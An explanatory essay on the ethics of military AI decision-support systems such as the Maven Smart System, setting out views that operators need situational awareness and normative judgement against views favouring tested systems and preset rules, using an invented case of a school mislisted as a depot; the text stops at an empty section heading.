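# Situational awareness and normative judgement as conditions for using military AI

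## How AI takes part in a decision to use force

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, identify possible targets and recommend what to do about them. Much of this software consists of decision-support systems, which analyse data and offer assessments or recommendations that people may accept or reject. A person formally decides whether to attack. Several people usually handle the system's output before an attack. An analyst confirms, for example, that a shape in an image is a truck, a targeting officer assembles the case for a strike, a legal adviser reviews that case and a commander approves it. All of them are operators of the system, because each uses or approves its output.

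The US Defense Department has been interested in automated data processing for commanders since the 1960s, according to E-International Relations (2022). In the 1980s its research agency ran a ten-year programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly to help commanders make sense of a battle. Large-scale use is recent. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of one platform, the Maven Smart System, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

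Many military ethicists, lawyers and governments accept this use of AI only if the person who approves an attack understands the situation, can judge it by law and morality, and accepts responsibility for the result. Others think this is the wrong condition, or that it is too weak. Knowing what the software does before a person approves an attack helps explain the disagreement.

### One target, from listing to strike

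Militaries divide an attack into steps: finding the target, identifying it, reviewing it, approving the attack, striking, and assessing the result. This is the targeting cycle, which soldiers often call the kill chain. In an invented case, an intelligence database lists a long, low building at the edge of a town as an ammunition depot. An analyst made that entry some years ago.

*Finding.* Software can put everything the military holds on the building in one place. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, mark possible targets in the video with a yellow box. The old listing, this morning's satellite image and a yellow box around a vehicle in the yard now appear on one screen.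 A person decides where to point the sensors and which box to examine more closely. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling the data.

*Identifying.* The model gives the vehicle a label, say "truck", and the analyst confirms or corrects it. CSIS stresses that people remain responsible for validating labels, and that Maven makes this quick. A former Maven official said that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also absorb thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. For the depot, the pattern might be that a large vehicle arrives every weekday morning. That would also fit several other kinds of building, and somebody has to think of them.

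In the reviewing stage, the targeting officer and the legal adviser ask whether the building is a lawful target and whom an attack would harm. Software can show where friendly forces and civilians are, answer questions about documents that users upload, and draft the report for the commander. Simpler drafting is already routine. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. A draft report on the invented building would repeat the word "depot" from the database unless a reviewer checked it.

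*Approving.* A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The commander must decide whether to hit the building, but all three criteria concern only how to hit it. The commander can approve, change the plan, ask for more information or refuse.

*Striking and assessing.* Once the user has chosen a weapon, they can send the order from the same screen. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has said that this work once took eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Those handovers took time, but each also gave a second person a chance to look at the target. After the strike, the same sensors show the damage. Software can compare before-and-after images, but people have to establish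 who was inside and whether the target's database entry was correct.

Only one of these steps is called approval, and it comes late. An article in E-International Relations argues that a military decision is the output of a process rather than a single moment, so software used anywhere in the process shapes the result, just as changing one ingredient changes a dish. Under US doctrine, Army and Marine Corps staffs plan "decision points", moments when they expect the commander to have to choose, and list in a table the events that should trigger each choice. If software assesses whether those events have occurred, it affects whether and when the commander faces a decision, and which options are available. In the invented case, the database entry, the label and the ranking have all influenced the decision before the commander reads anything.

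### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Public argument about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A drone that circles over a town and dives at any vehicle matching a stored profile would be one. If it hit a vehicle, nobody would have approved that particular attack. A decision-support system, by contrast, keeps a human in the loop, because a person must approve any use of force. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) includes this feature in its definition of decision support, in which a human expert can accept or reject what the algorithm suggests.

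This distinction has practical consequences. Anthropic supplied its language model Claude for use in Maven, but its contract terms restricted the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove those terms, the company refused, and in 2026 the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is challenging that designation in court.

Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons can use similar technology. A model that draws a box around a truck for an analyst could also steer a weapon towards it; the difference lies in what happens between detecting the target and striking it. Having a human in the loop establishes only that somebody approved the strike, not what that person knew, how long they had, or whether they could realistically have refused. Campaigns against "killer robots" rely on vivid images of machines that fire on their own,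 and E-International Relations warns that a narrow focus on control over weapons can distract from less visible changes in how people reach decisions earlier in the process.

### What the operator has to grasp

The situation picture is the display or data set that represents the battlefield, including the map, the boxes drawn on it and labels such as "depot". Situational awareness is a person's own grasp of what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The U.S. Army blurs the two in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, which states that Maven processes battlefield data to improve "situational awareness", but what the software directly improves is the picture. An analyst can misread an excellent picture, and an officer who drove past a building last week may know more about it than the screen shows. The picture can also be out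 of date. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the elementary school in Minab, Iran, where a missile killed at least 168 people according to UN and Iranian officials, had once stood inside the perimeter of a military compound.

The standard definition of situational awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who developed it in work on pilots and cockpits. The definition has three levels: perception of the things present in a given space and time, comprehension of what they mean, and projection of what they will do in the near future.

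At the depot, perception is seeing the vehicle at the gate. Comprehension is understanding that the vehicle is a school bus, and that the building is therefore probably no longer a depot, even if the database still lists it as one. Projection is expecting children there at eight tomorrow. Each level depends on the one before, and each can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. The analyst may never look at the yard, or she may look and mistake the bus for a supply truck. She may also recognise the bus but not ask when it will be back, so that a satellite image of the empty yard at six in the morning falsely reassures everyone.

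Software helps more at some of the three levels than at others. Computer-vision models are built for tasks like spotting a vehicle in hours of video. A model could also learn to label school buses, but inferring from a bus that the listing is wrong draws on knowledge that may not be in any data feed: what buildings in this town look like, when its school year starts, how old the entry is and who made it.

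Once the operator has reached all three levels of situational awareness, she knows that the building is a school and that the children come at eight. She still has to see that this counts against the strike. This requires normative orientation, which is a working grasp of the applicable law, orders and moral principles, together with readiness to act on them. An officer without it could predict exactly when the children will arrive and treat that, like a wind forecast, as one more input to the timing of the attack.

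The children count against the strike, but they may not rule it out. If fighters really did store rockets in the cellar, the operator would have to weigh that too, within the limits set by the law of war. But she has to begin by treating the children as a reason not to strike. She also has to act on that reason, perhaps by telling the commander, asking for a fresh image, proposing a different time or refusing to sign. A person who privately thinks the strike is wrong but passes the file along grasps the reason but isn't ready to act on it.

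Awareness and orientation can fail separately, so fixing one may not fix the other. Better information would help a conscientious officer who approves a strike because she mistakes a bus for a supply truck, but not an indifferent colleague who already knows it is a bus.

### Too much trust and too little

Even a careful operator cannot check everything and has to rely on the system for some of it. The operator can rely on it too little or too much. Automation bias is relying on automated output more than its reliability warrants. Kahn and colleagues, following earlier research, divide it into errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the system raised no alert. For example, nobody looks for civilians near the depot because Maven flags none. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice. For example, the system labels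 the bus a "truck", and the analyst confirms the label although the image clearly shows a bus.

The words "more than its reliability warrants" matter in that definition because an operator can follow a system into a mistake without being biased. If a usually accurate system makes a rare mistake, and the operator has no sign of a problem and no time to look further, the operator is unlucky. An operator shows the bias by not looking further despite having reason and opportunity to do so, or by discounting what they saw.

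Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects automated advice that is correct or better than their own judgement. If the software flagged the vehicle as a bus and the targeting officer dismissed the warning because "that building has always been a depot", the result for the children would be the same. Kahn and colleagues give a historical example in which human judgement did not err on the side of caution. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655. On their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and trusted their own mistaken judgement.

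Calibrated trust lies between the two and means relying on a system only as much as its reliability in the conditions at hand justifies. Reliability varies with those conditions. A model may label trucks on open desert roads very well and do badly with buses under trees, and an operator who has only seen it work in the desert will expect too much of it in a town. Accuracy can itself make calibration harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. After hundreds of correct labels in a row, an analyst has less reason to examine the next one, which may be a mislabelled bus.

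### The Maven Smart System at the end of 2026

Project Maven comes up most often in current debate, partly because so much about it is public. The Pentagon founded it in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analytics company, took over as the main industrial partner. Strictly, "Maven" refers to the whole programme, including its image-recognition models, and the Maven Smart System is the platform on which operators see and use the results. Besides the functions in the depot example, the platform includes tools for managing a battle, planning operations and deciding which intelligence to release to allies.

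The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Every US combatant command uses the system, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Defense One, 2026), and the department is extending it to logistics, readiness and budgets. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a formal programme with its own budget line. On 1 October a new licence opened it to all Marine Corps commands, including the reserves. Until then only certain units had access, and only over a secret network.

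The figures for output are just as large. Stanley credits Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. These figures measure speed and labour, and those from Iran come from officials who are promoting the system. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour or quality of judgement, but it gives no error rates to show that rigour and judgement are maintained.

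Other armed forces have their own systems or are buying Maven. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, and Ukraine runs several home-grown systems, including Delta, that pool data from battlefield sensors. Ukraine has also used Maven widely, and NATO's military headquarters, which adopted it in 2025, declared it ready for routine use across the alliance in June 2026, according to CNA's *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*. Poland signed a five-year contract for Maven on 27 November, Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026) reports. The contract is worth about $300 million and will give every branch of the Polish forces access to the system, under the name Saturn, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. Germany has declined to buy Maven for now and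 wants its own system from 2027, France is developing one called Arcadia, and the Netherlands is looking for a European replacement for the Palantir software it already has. These countries say they are worried about depending on an American supplier, and the systems they want instead would have much the same functions.

The US Army held a week of instruction for its trainers in February 2026, and its instructors are still developing a standard course for the soldiers who will operate Maven. The Army plans to make the course eight hours long.

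## The view that users must understand the situation and judge it themselves

People ordinarily excuse a nurse who injects the wrong drug from a vial that somebody else mislabelled. They also excuse a driver whose brakes fail without warning. The nurse didn't know what she was doing, and the driver had no control over it. The view that operators must understand an attack and judge it themselves applies this everyday idea about blame to military AI:

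1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and had control over it.
2. Using force lawfully and ethically requires someone who is responsible for it.
3. So whoever uses AI to apply force must have both the knowledge and the control.

Without the words "should have known", an operator could escape blame by not looking. Devitt (2022) distinguishes recklessness from negligence, neither of which requires an intent to harm. A reckless person foresees the harm and does nothing to prevent it, while a negligent person never considers the probable consequences. In the earlier example, a database lists a building as an ammunition depot, although it is now a school. An officer who approves the strike without opening that morning's image, which shows a school bus in the yard, can't plead ignorance.

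Koch (2022), in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, traces the word "responsibility" to the courtroom, where a person has to answer a judge's questions about their actions. On his account, responsibility connects the person who bears it with the people in their care and with an authority to whom they must justify themselves. If a strike kills children and no person can answer for it, there is nobody for the parents to question or a court to judge.

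The argument shows that somebody needs knowledge and control, but not that the operator does. Perhaps the engineer who tested the software, or the general who wrote the rules for its use, could answer for the strike instead. Defenders can reply that neither of them knows about the bus. The facts that determine whether an attack is acceptable may emerge only on the day, and only someone who looks at that particular attack can take them into account. This reply is convincing for attacks on buildings in towns, but less so where little can change between writing the rule and firing.

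The argument does not excuse an army when nobody is responsible for a use of force. If operators cannot know enough to be responsible, and nobody else is, the army should not have used force in that way.

### Why facts and norms are both necessary

Koch calls awareness that matches the actual situation "truth" and choices that match the applicable norms "goodness". Responsible action needs both, because a person has to be able to explain what they did and why they thought it was right. An indifferent officer who knows that the building is a school can tell a judge exactly what she did, but if asked why she thought it permissible, she can say only that the software ranked the option first. Wolf von Baudissin, the general whose ideas shaped West Germany's armed forces in the 1950s, warned that a soldier without moral commitments risks becoming a mere functionary of violence. A conscientious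 officer who mistook the bus for a supply truck may have a flawless justification for hitting a depot, but it does not apply to the school that the missile hit.

Normative orientation is also more than completing a checklist. Axel Siegemund, in Ethics and Armed Forces' *Digital Escalation Potential*, describes specialists who tick off ethical requirements and profess a morality that they don't have. For Koch, responsibility includes the willingness to act well where rules are missing or contradict each other. Suppose fighters are launching rockets from the school's cellar, and the officer has instructions both to protect her own troops and to spare the children. Even if a form has a box for each instruction, she still has to decide what to do.

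Understanding the situation and judging it also affect each other. Devitt suggests that a morally disengaged operator may perceive what is on the screen without working out what it means. This is plausible, because someone who doesn't care who uses a depot has little reason to wonder why a bus is parked there. If so, an army can't leave the ethics until after operators have the facts.

### Koch's engines for the mind and the will

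Wolfgang Koch, who has developed this view most fully, is a physicist and the chief scientist of Fraunhofer FKIE, a German institute that does much of its research for defence. According to his biography at the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, he also co-founded and co-chairs a working group on responsible technology for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European project to link crewed fighter jets with drones. Koch therefore has a professional stake in systems of this kind, which is relevant when weighing his argument that armies need them.

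Koch (2024) divides military AI into two kinds of engine. A cognitive engine assists perception by combining data from sensors, observers and mission files into a situation picture. A volitive engine, named after the Latin for "will", helps to carry out decisions by turning a person's overall choice into a chain of commands that run automatically. In the depot case, a cognitive engine produces the map with the yellow box around the vehicle. If the commander then orders a watch on the building until noon, a volitive engine could pick a drone, plan its route, point its camera and send a replacement when fuel runs low. The person uses the cognitive engine's picture to make the decision that the volitive engine helps to carry out.

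Koch says that such engines "excarnate" human abilities, meaning that they move processes from the human body into machines, which run them faster and on far more data. He also counts autopilots and missile guidance as AI, so he sees the ethical problem as an old one that has become more acute. He likes to cite Baudissin, who expected as early as 1957 that automation would free people for work that suits human beings.

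Koch holds that only persons perceive and act in the full sense, however capable machines become, and distinguishes a person as "somebody" from a machine as "something". In Koch's view, responsibility makes sense only if someone takes it on voluntarily, which requires free will, so a machine can behave neither responsibly nor irresponsibly. *Who Decides What to Do?* (Koch and Matter, 2024) likewise reserves responsibility for humans with a capacity for freedom. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI-Based Defense Systems* (2021), Koch supports the distinction between persons and machines by citing the philosopher Robert Spaemann, who held that the purpose of an artificial thing lies in whoever made or uses it. A commander may leave subordinate decisions to a machine, but delegating them is a human decision for which the commander is responsible.

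Koch makes many metaphysical claims here, and he states them more than he argues for them. Readers who think computers perceive, or who doubt free will, won't accept them. The practical conclusion requires much weaker assumptions. Today's software cannot appear before a court, accept punishment or owe anything to the children in the school. Even if it recognised a bus more reliably than any analyst, the parents would still need a person to question.

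Koch's ethics begins with human dignity, which the first article of Germany's constitution declares inviolable. He stresses that hostile soldiers have this dignity too, so operators can't treat them as mere objects on a screen. Even during the Cold War, he notes, German military documents referred to "opponents" to fight, not "enemies" to destroy. Koch doesn't infer from human dignity, as some critics of autonomous weapons do, that no machine should ever select a person to kill. He asks how engineers can build systems that people can use responsibly, and sets aside both proposals to ban AI from military systems and the attitude that ethics is a pleasant extra as long as it doesn't reduce performance.

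### The citizen in uniform

Koch bases his idea of the responsible soldier on a German tradition. The founders of the Bundeswehr, West Germany's post-war armed forces, wanted it to contrast with the Nazi Wehrmacht. According to Baudissin, their leadership philosophy, *Innere Führung* ("leadership from within"), aims to reconcile the needs of a working army with the principles of a democratic constitutional state. Its model is the citizen in uniform, a soldier who remains part of society and keeps a conscience while on duty. Koch writes in *Verantwortung und Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence") that conscience has to guide obedience, and that more is at stake with AI because it gives soldiers so much more power.

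In this tradition, a superior sets the end, usually with a time limit and the means available. Subordinates choose how to reach it and report back, so that the superior can correct them. If the order is to keep ammunition from reaching the front before Friday, an officer who understands that purpose can see that hitting a school wouldn't help, and may propose blocking a road at night instead. If her job is only to accept or reject the next item on a ranked list, she has little chance to suggest blocking the road.

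AI can also put this arrangement under pressure from above. Koch and Ansgar Rieks, a retired general and former deputy chief of the German Air Force, gave a joint interview to Ethics and Armed Forces, titled *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*. Rieks imagined a brigade commander who can now watch a single squad go right around a tree and knows that left would be better, and he asked whether the commander should intervene. He also expected AI to shorten decision cycles from eight hours to eight minutes, which would force armies to reassign responsibilities.

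Koch worries about what ethics today's soldiers will have. The founders of *Innere Führung* were committed Christians, and he notes that perhaps half of today's German soldiers belong to no church. The argument from knowledge and control doesn't depend on religion, and an atheist can refuse to sign a strike order, but the readiness to refuse must have some source. Koch suggests exposing soldiers to simulated dilemmas before a mission and rethinking the military oath along the lines of the Hippocratic oath. It is unclear whether either would make an officer more likely to speak up at the decisive moment.

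### Can it be irresponsible to do without AI?

The joint interview takes its title from Koch's claim that an army that does without superior technology also gives up the ability to act responsibly. This follows from his premises. If responsibility requires awareness, and a person can no longer make sense of a battlefield without software that combines the data, then refusing the software means choosing to act without enough awareness to be responsible. Rieks made a similar point about control. He thinks humans need AI support to stay in the loop, whereas critics argue that armies shouldn't use AI because humans can't keep up with it. He added that an army that refused this support might fulfil its responsibility perfectly and lose every conflict.

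Much depends on what the technology is superior at. Software that shortens the time to a strike may help to win a war, but an army can buy it without also buying software that can distinguish a school bus from a supply truck. Koch accepts that someone could develop ethically irresponsible AI drones. He also admitted that the war in Ukraine had surprised him, because he had long believed that modern algorithms would clear some of the fog of war and permit surgical precision, but found that the transparent battlefield there was lethal. His claim is convincing for tools that improve an operator's understanding. An army can find out whether a given tool does this by testing it, but can't infer it from the tool's speed or range.

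Koch also accepts that in some cases nobody can judge each shot. His example is a frigate under attack from missiles that fly just above the water. The crew sees them so late that the defences must select and engage them automatically. Koch says the commander is still responsible because he switches the system on deliberately, and wouldn't do so while arriving in Kiel during its maritime festival. Designers and mission planners share the responsibility, since they set the system's parameters. This is compatible with the argument because the commander knows nearly everything that matters from knowing the conditions. On the open sea, an object racing towards a warship just above the waves is very probably a missile, whereas a long, low building at the edge of a town can't be identified as a military target with similar confidence from its appearance and location.

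Rieks wants anyone who judges an individual case always to be able to overrule the machine. He cited the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, a choice he thought an automated system would almost certainly have rejected. But he also cited the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, which he said the aircraft's anti-collision systems would have prevented if a human controller had not intervened. A right to overrule allows for human judgement but does not ensure that it is good. Rieks pointed out that it also exposes the operator to blame, whether she follows bad advice or rejects good advice.

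### Devitt's conditions, and operators who cannot meet them

Drawing on the philosopher Matthew Talbert, the University of Queensland researcher Kate Devitt names three conditions that operators in this position would have to meet before others could fairly hold them responsible. They would need free will, meaning agency over their own decisions; situational awareness; and capable action, meaning the capacity to do what they intend while events are unfolding. Free will and capable action are both parts of control, but a person can have one without the other. An officer may see the bus and freely decide that the strike is wrong, but be unable to act on that decision because she cannot reach the commander before the launch.

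Devitt holds that situational awareness must cover the software as well as the battlefield. When a system labels an object, the operator must verify the label or have grounds to trust it. When a language model interprets the rules of engagement, an expert must check the interpretation. When software infers who is meeting in a house and why, the operator must know when such inferences tend to fail. The US Army plans an eight-hour course for Maven operators, which seems unlikely to teach much of this.

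Armies often blame civilian deaths on "bad apples", soldiers who kill civilians deliberately, or "mad apples", soldiers who have lost the ability to make decisions in war. Devitt adds "cooked" apples, well-meaning people whom an institution puts where they can't meet the conditions for responsibility. Some disengage and stop feeling responsible. Others become what she calls extreme moral witnesses, who feel the humanity of their targets so intensely that killing them violates their own beliefs. Still others take the blame for a failure they only partly controlled. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. The last two groups can suffer moral injury, a lasting psychological harm from feeling ethically compromised.

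Devitt's main example is a civilian accident. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The test driver was on her phone, and she alone was held legally responsible. But Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one and made the safety system less sensitive. The car sounded its alarm a fifth of a second before impact. Decades of research, some of it on wartime radar operators, had shown that people's attention wanders when they only monitor a machine. Devitt accepts that the driver was at fault, but the company had given her a task that people predictably do badly.

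Devitt's military example fits less well. In 2015, an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined twelve of the sixteen personnel involved, and Devitt objects that nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the systems behind the error. But the twelve included a general, so the blame did not fall only on low-ranking personnel.

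She is careful not to exaggerate the psychological harm. One air force study put post-traumatic stress disorder among pilots of remotely piloted aircraft at about 6 percent, and she notes that most do the job without such injury. As one remedy, she suggests that AI could limit how many disturbing images operators see, for example when they assess the damage after a strike. This fits poorly with the rest of her account, because those images may also be how an operator discovers that the "depot" was a school.

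Devitt also proposes structured interviews with operators, before a system enters service, about when they felt free, capable and responsible. The answers could reveal where a design leaves people feeling powerless. They would not identify an operator who feels fully in control but misunderstands the situation, so she recommends combining the interviews with existing tests of situational awareness.

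### NATO's principles

NATO has adopted a version of this view as policy. Its 2021 AI strategy commits the allies to six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principle of responsibility and accountability calls for judgement, care and clear human responsibility. Explainability requires that people can understand a system adequately, and governability requires that they can control it, including by switching it off when it behaves in unintended ways. Koch appeals to the strategy when he calls the responsibility of human decision-makers pivotal.

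The principles do not specify which people must know what. A ministry might claim to meet them because its engineers understand the model and a named office answers for it, even if the officer who approves the strikes does not know where the label "depot" came from. That would not satisfy the view Koch and Devitt defend. Supporters of military AI in Germany have made a related criticism. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation's *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* ("More AI for Defence and Resilience") argues in its introduction that accepted principles such as "human-in-command" fall short and take too little account of structural conditions within the Bundeswehr. In its report on a workshop of more than 50 experts in autumn 2025, the foundation states that responsibility for AI missions lies with humans, but also that armed forces cannot do without AI.

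### Acting on partial knowledge

An experienced soldier might find this view unrealistic. Gunners in the First World War fired at map references, and bomber crews in the Second dropped bombs through cloud. If responsibility required full knowledge, hardly anyone in the history of war would have been responsible for anything, and no army could fight responsibly now. Devitt invites this objection when she writes that a person who was only "partially informed" cannot be blameworthy unless they kept themselves from being informed, which, taken literally, excuses almost everybody.

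The better version of the condition requires adequate knowledge, including knowledge of the gaps. Koch's central question is how to decide well using reliable situation pictures and insight into their deficiencies, or "known unknowns". In his essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, he says that situation pictures never reflect reality accurately. They can contain nonexistent objects and omit real ones. He thinks people can still act responsibly on imperfect data, provided they know the limits of the methods that produced the picture.

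Two officers might see the same building on different screens, one labelled "depot" and the other "depot, entry six years old, no inspection since". Neither officer knows what is inside, but the second knows that her information may be out of date and can ask for a new image, wait or refuse. A clean digital map makes it easy to forget that the target is out of sight, which a gunner in 1916 could hardly forget. A confidence score may not help, because 95 percent confidence that an image shows a truck is not the probability that the building is still a depot.

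Neither Koch nor Devitt says how much knowledge is adequate, and the threshold presumably varies with the number of lives at risk and the time available. A defender of the view can still say that an officer who could have waited an hour for a new image but didn't has less excuse than one who was under fire. The hardest gaps in knowledge to deal with are those that nobody involved suspects, and no demand on operators will remove them.

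Other gaps are visible only to people who can inspect the system. In an interview with Dickmann (2026), Koch said that armed forces must understand how their algorithms work, control the data behind them and be able to update them independently. He thinks complete independence from foreign suppliers is barely achievable, but hopes for partial independence in critical areas. This matters to countries such as Poland, which has bought Maven from an American company. If the labelling model performs badly on buses under trees, a Polish officer will find out before a strike only if someone who has seen the test results tells her.

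## The view that tested systems and rules set in advance matter more

An army that has the test results can act on them instead of relying on an officer to remember them. It could forbid using the labelling model under trees, or have the software hold back any building whose database entry is more than a year old. In the depot example, the rule about old entries would have protected the school even if every operator had been tired or indifferent.

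Some people think that measures like these matter more than the operator's judgement at the moment of attack. They want to know whether a system attacks the right things, under conditions people have tested and within limits they have set. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, takes roughly this position in the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He can imagine AI choosing targets if people are confident it will strike only where they intend.

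Defenders of this view write mostly about autonomous weapons, but the argument also applies to decision support. If the software's recommendations are better than the decisions an operator would make alone, allowing her to reject them may lead to avoidable deaths.

### Arkin's comparison with real soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for this view. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he claims that future robots could obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, and so kill fewer civilians. He doesn't claim that they could behave perfectly.

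One advantage is a better view of the battlefield. Robots could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls, and combine information from many sources faster than any person could. Arkin also thinks that robots would benefit from lacking some human traits. A soldier who isn't sure whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot can hold its fire because a commander can sacrifice it. It can also be free of fear and the desire to avenge a comrade. Arkin adds that a robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, which might deter some soldiers from committing them.

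His evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. The troops had received ethics training, but about 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

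The figures count against comparing machines with an ideal operator who is informed, conscientious and willing to speak up. But they describe troops on the ground, many of them angry or under fire, whereas an analyst at a screen is usually not in danger. The mistake at the depot comes from an old database entry and a misreading of a bus, not from rage. Arkin's points about sensors and data are therefore more relevant to decision support than his points about emotion.

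He also says that the thinking behind atrocities, such as revenge, is alien to AI and likely to remain so. He had in mind robots whose prohibitions engineers write out explicitly. Today's computer-vision models learn from examples and can reproduce a prejudice without feeling anything. If analysts labelled every man near a weapons cache as a fighter, a model trained on their labels would probably do the same.

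Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", a program that checks each attack before the robot fires. The attack must not violate any prohibition that engineers have derived from the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are orders about when troops may use force. A human commander must also have given the robot an obligation to attack. The governor can apply these rules only to the facts it receives, so a ban on attacking schools does not protect a school that the input labels a depot. Arkin lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain. In a later chapter published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he estimated that such technology was probably a decade or two away from the battlefield.

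In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow reviews the debate between Arkin and his critics. He concedes that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but he thinks it is still strong enough to support a ban.

### What the data showed aboard the USS Vincennes

Arkin warns of "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. His example is the crew of the USS Vincennes, who killed all 290 people aboard Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system.

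The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower claim. It concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a type of code that airliners use, although military aircraft can use it too. Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending and had sent a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Aegis tracked the aircraft and displayed data about it, but the crew had to identify it.

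This supports Arkin's point about stress. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, the crew had only minutes, and they gave the captain information that the data contradicted. But an automatic system might still have fired on the airliner. The aircraft was flying towards the ship from an airport that Iran's air force also used, and it did not answer radio warnings. Those facts might have been enough to trigger a rule for automatic fire, unless whoever wrote the rule had considered airliners.

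The display design also contributed. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive readings on a small screen to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. A clearer display might have saved the passengers while leaving the decision with the captain.

### Judgement exercised before the attack

Defenders of tested systems think people still exercise judgement. Engineers do so when they decide what a system may attack, testers when they decide how much error to accept, and commanders when they write the rules of engagement and choose to deploy the system in a particular place. In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt require sound moral goals in the design, technology mature enough to achieve them, and a decision to deploy that follows the norms of just war. They prefer international rules of this kind to a ban on autonomous weapons, because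 they think a ban would discourage research into making such systems trustworthy and drive development into secret programmes.

Setting rules in advance has advantages because the people who write them can consult lawyers and test them on thousands of past cases, and others can criticise them before anyone gets hurt. Nobody can test beforehand what a particular officer will decide in the moment.

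Some situations also leave an operator little to decide once an attack has begun. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in Ethics and Armed Forces, describes an autonomous system that clears an enemy trench within a small area and a short period. An artillery crew shelling the same trench would not make a new judgement with every shell, so according to the article there is no obvious need for an operator to oversee each of the system's attacks. But soldiers in the trench may surrender, and a drone close enough to see their raised hands arguably has to respond, although a gunner several miles away would not be expected to.

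In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (2020), Anthony Pfaff, a professor at the US Army War College, objects to campaigners who want operators to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and the means to abort. He argues that soldiers rarely have such awareness and cannot call back a bullet, so it is odd to ban new weapons for failing a standard that existing weapons don't meet. He still wants operators to know how the machine works and to be able to prevent violations by authorising or monitoring its actions. Where they cannot intervene, he would allow a system only if commanders can trust it to perform at least as well as human soldiers.

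Pfaff's test requires figures for both human and machine performance. If one in every hundred targets a system recommended were wrong, there would be 130 mistakes among the 13,000 targets in Iran that a Pentagon official says Maven helped to strike. Whether that is better or worse than humans would do depends on how many mistakes the same staff would have made without the software, and how many of its errors they catch. Neither number can be worked out from the official's figure. An average error rate can also conceal repeated mistakes, because copies of one model share its weaknesses. If a model misreads buses under trees, it will do so at every headquarters that uses it, whereas an analyst's misreading is confined to one desk. However, engineers can also correct the model everywhere at once.

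### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

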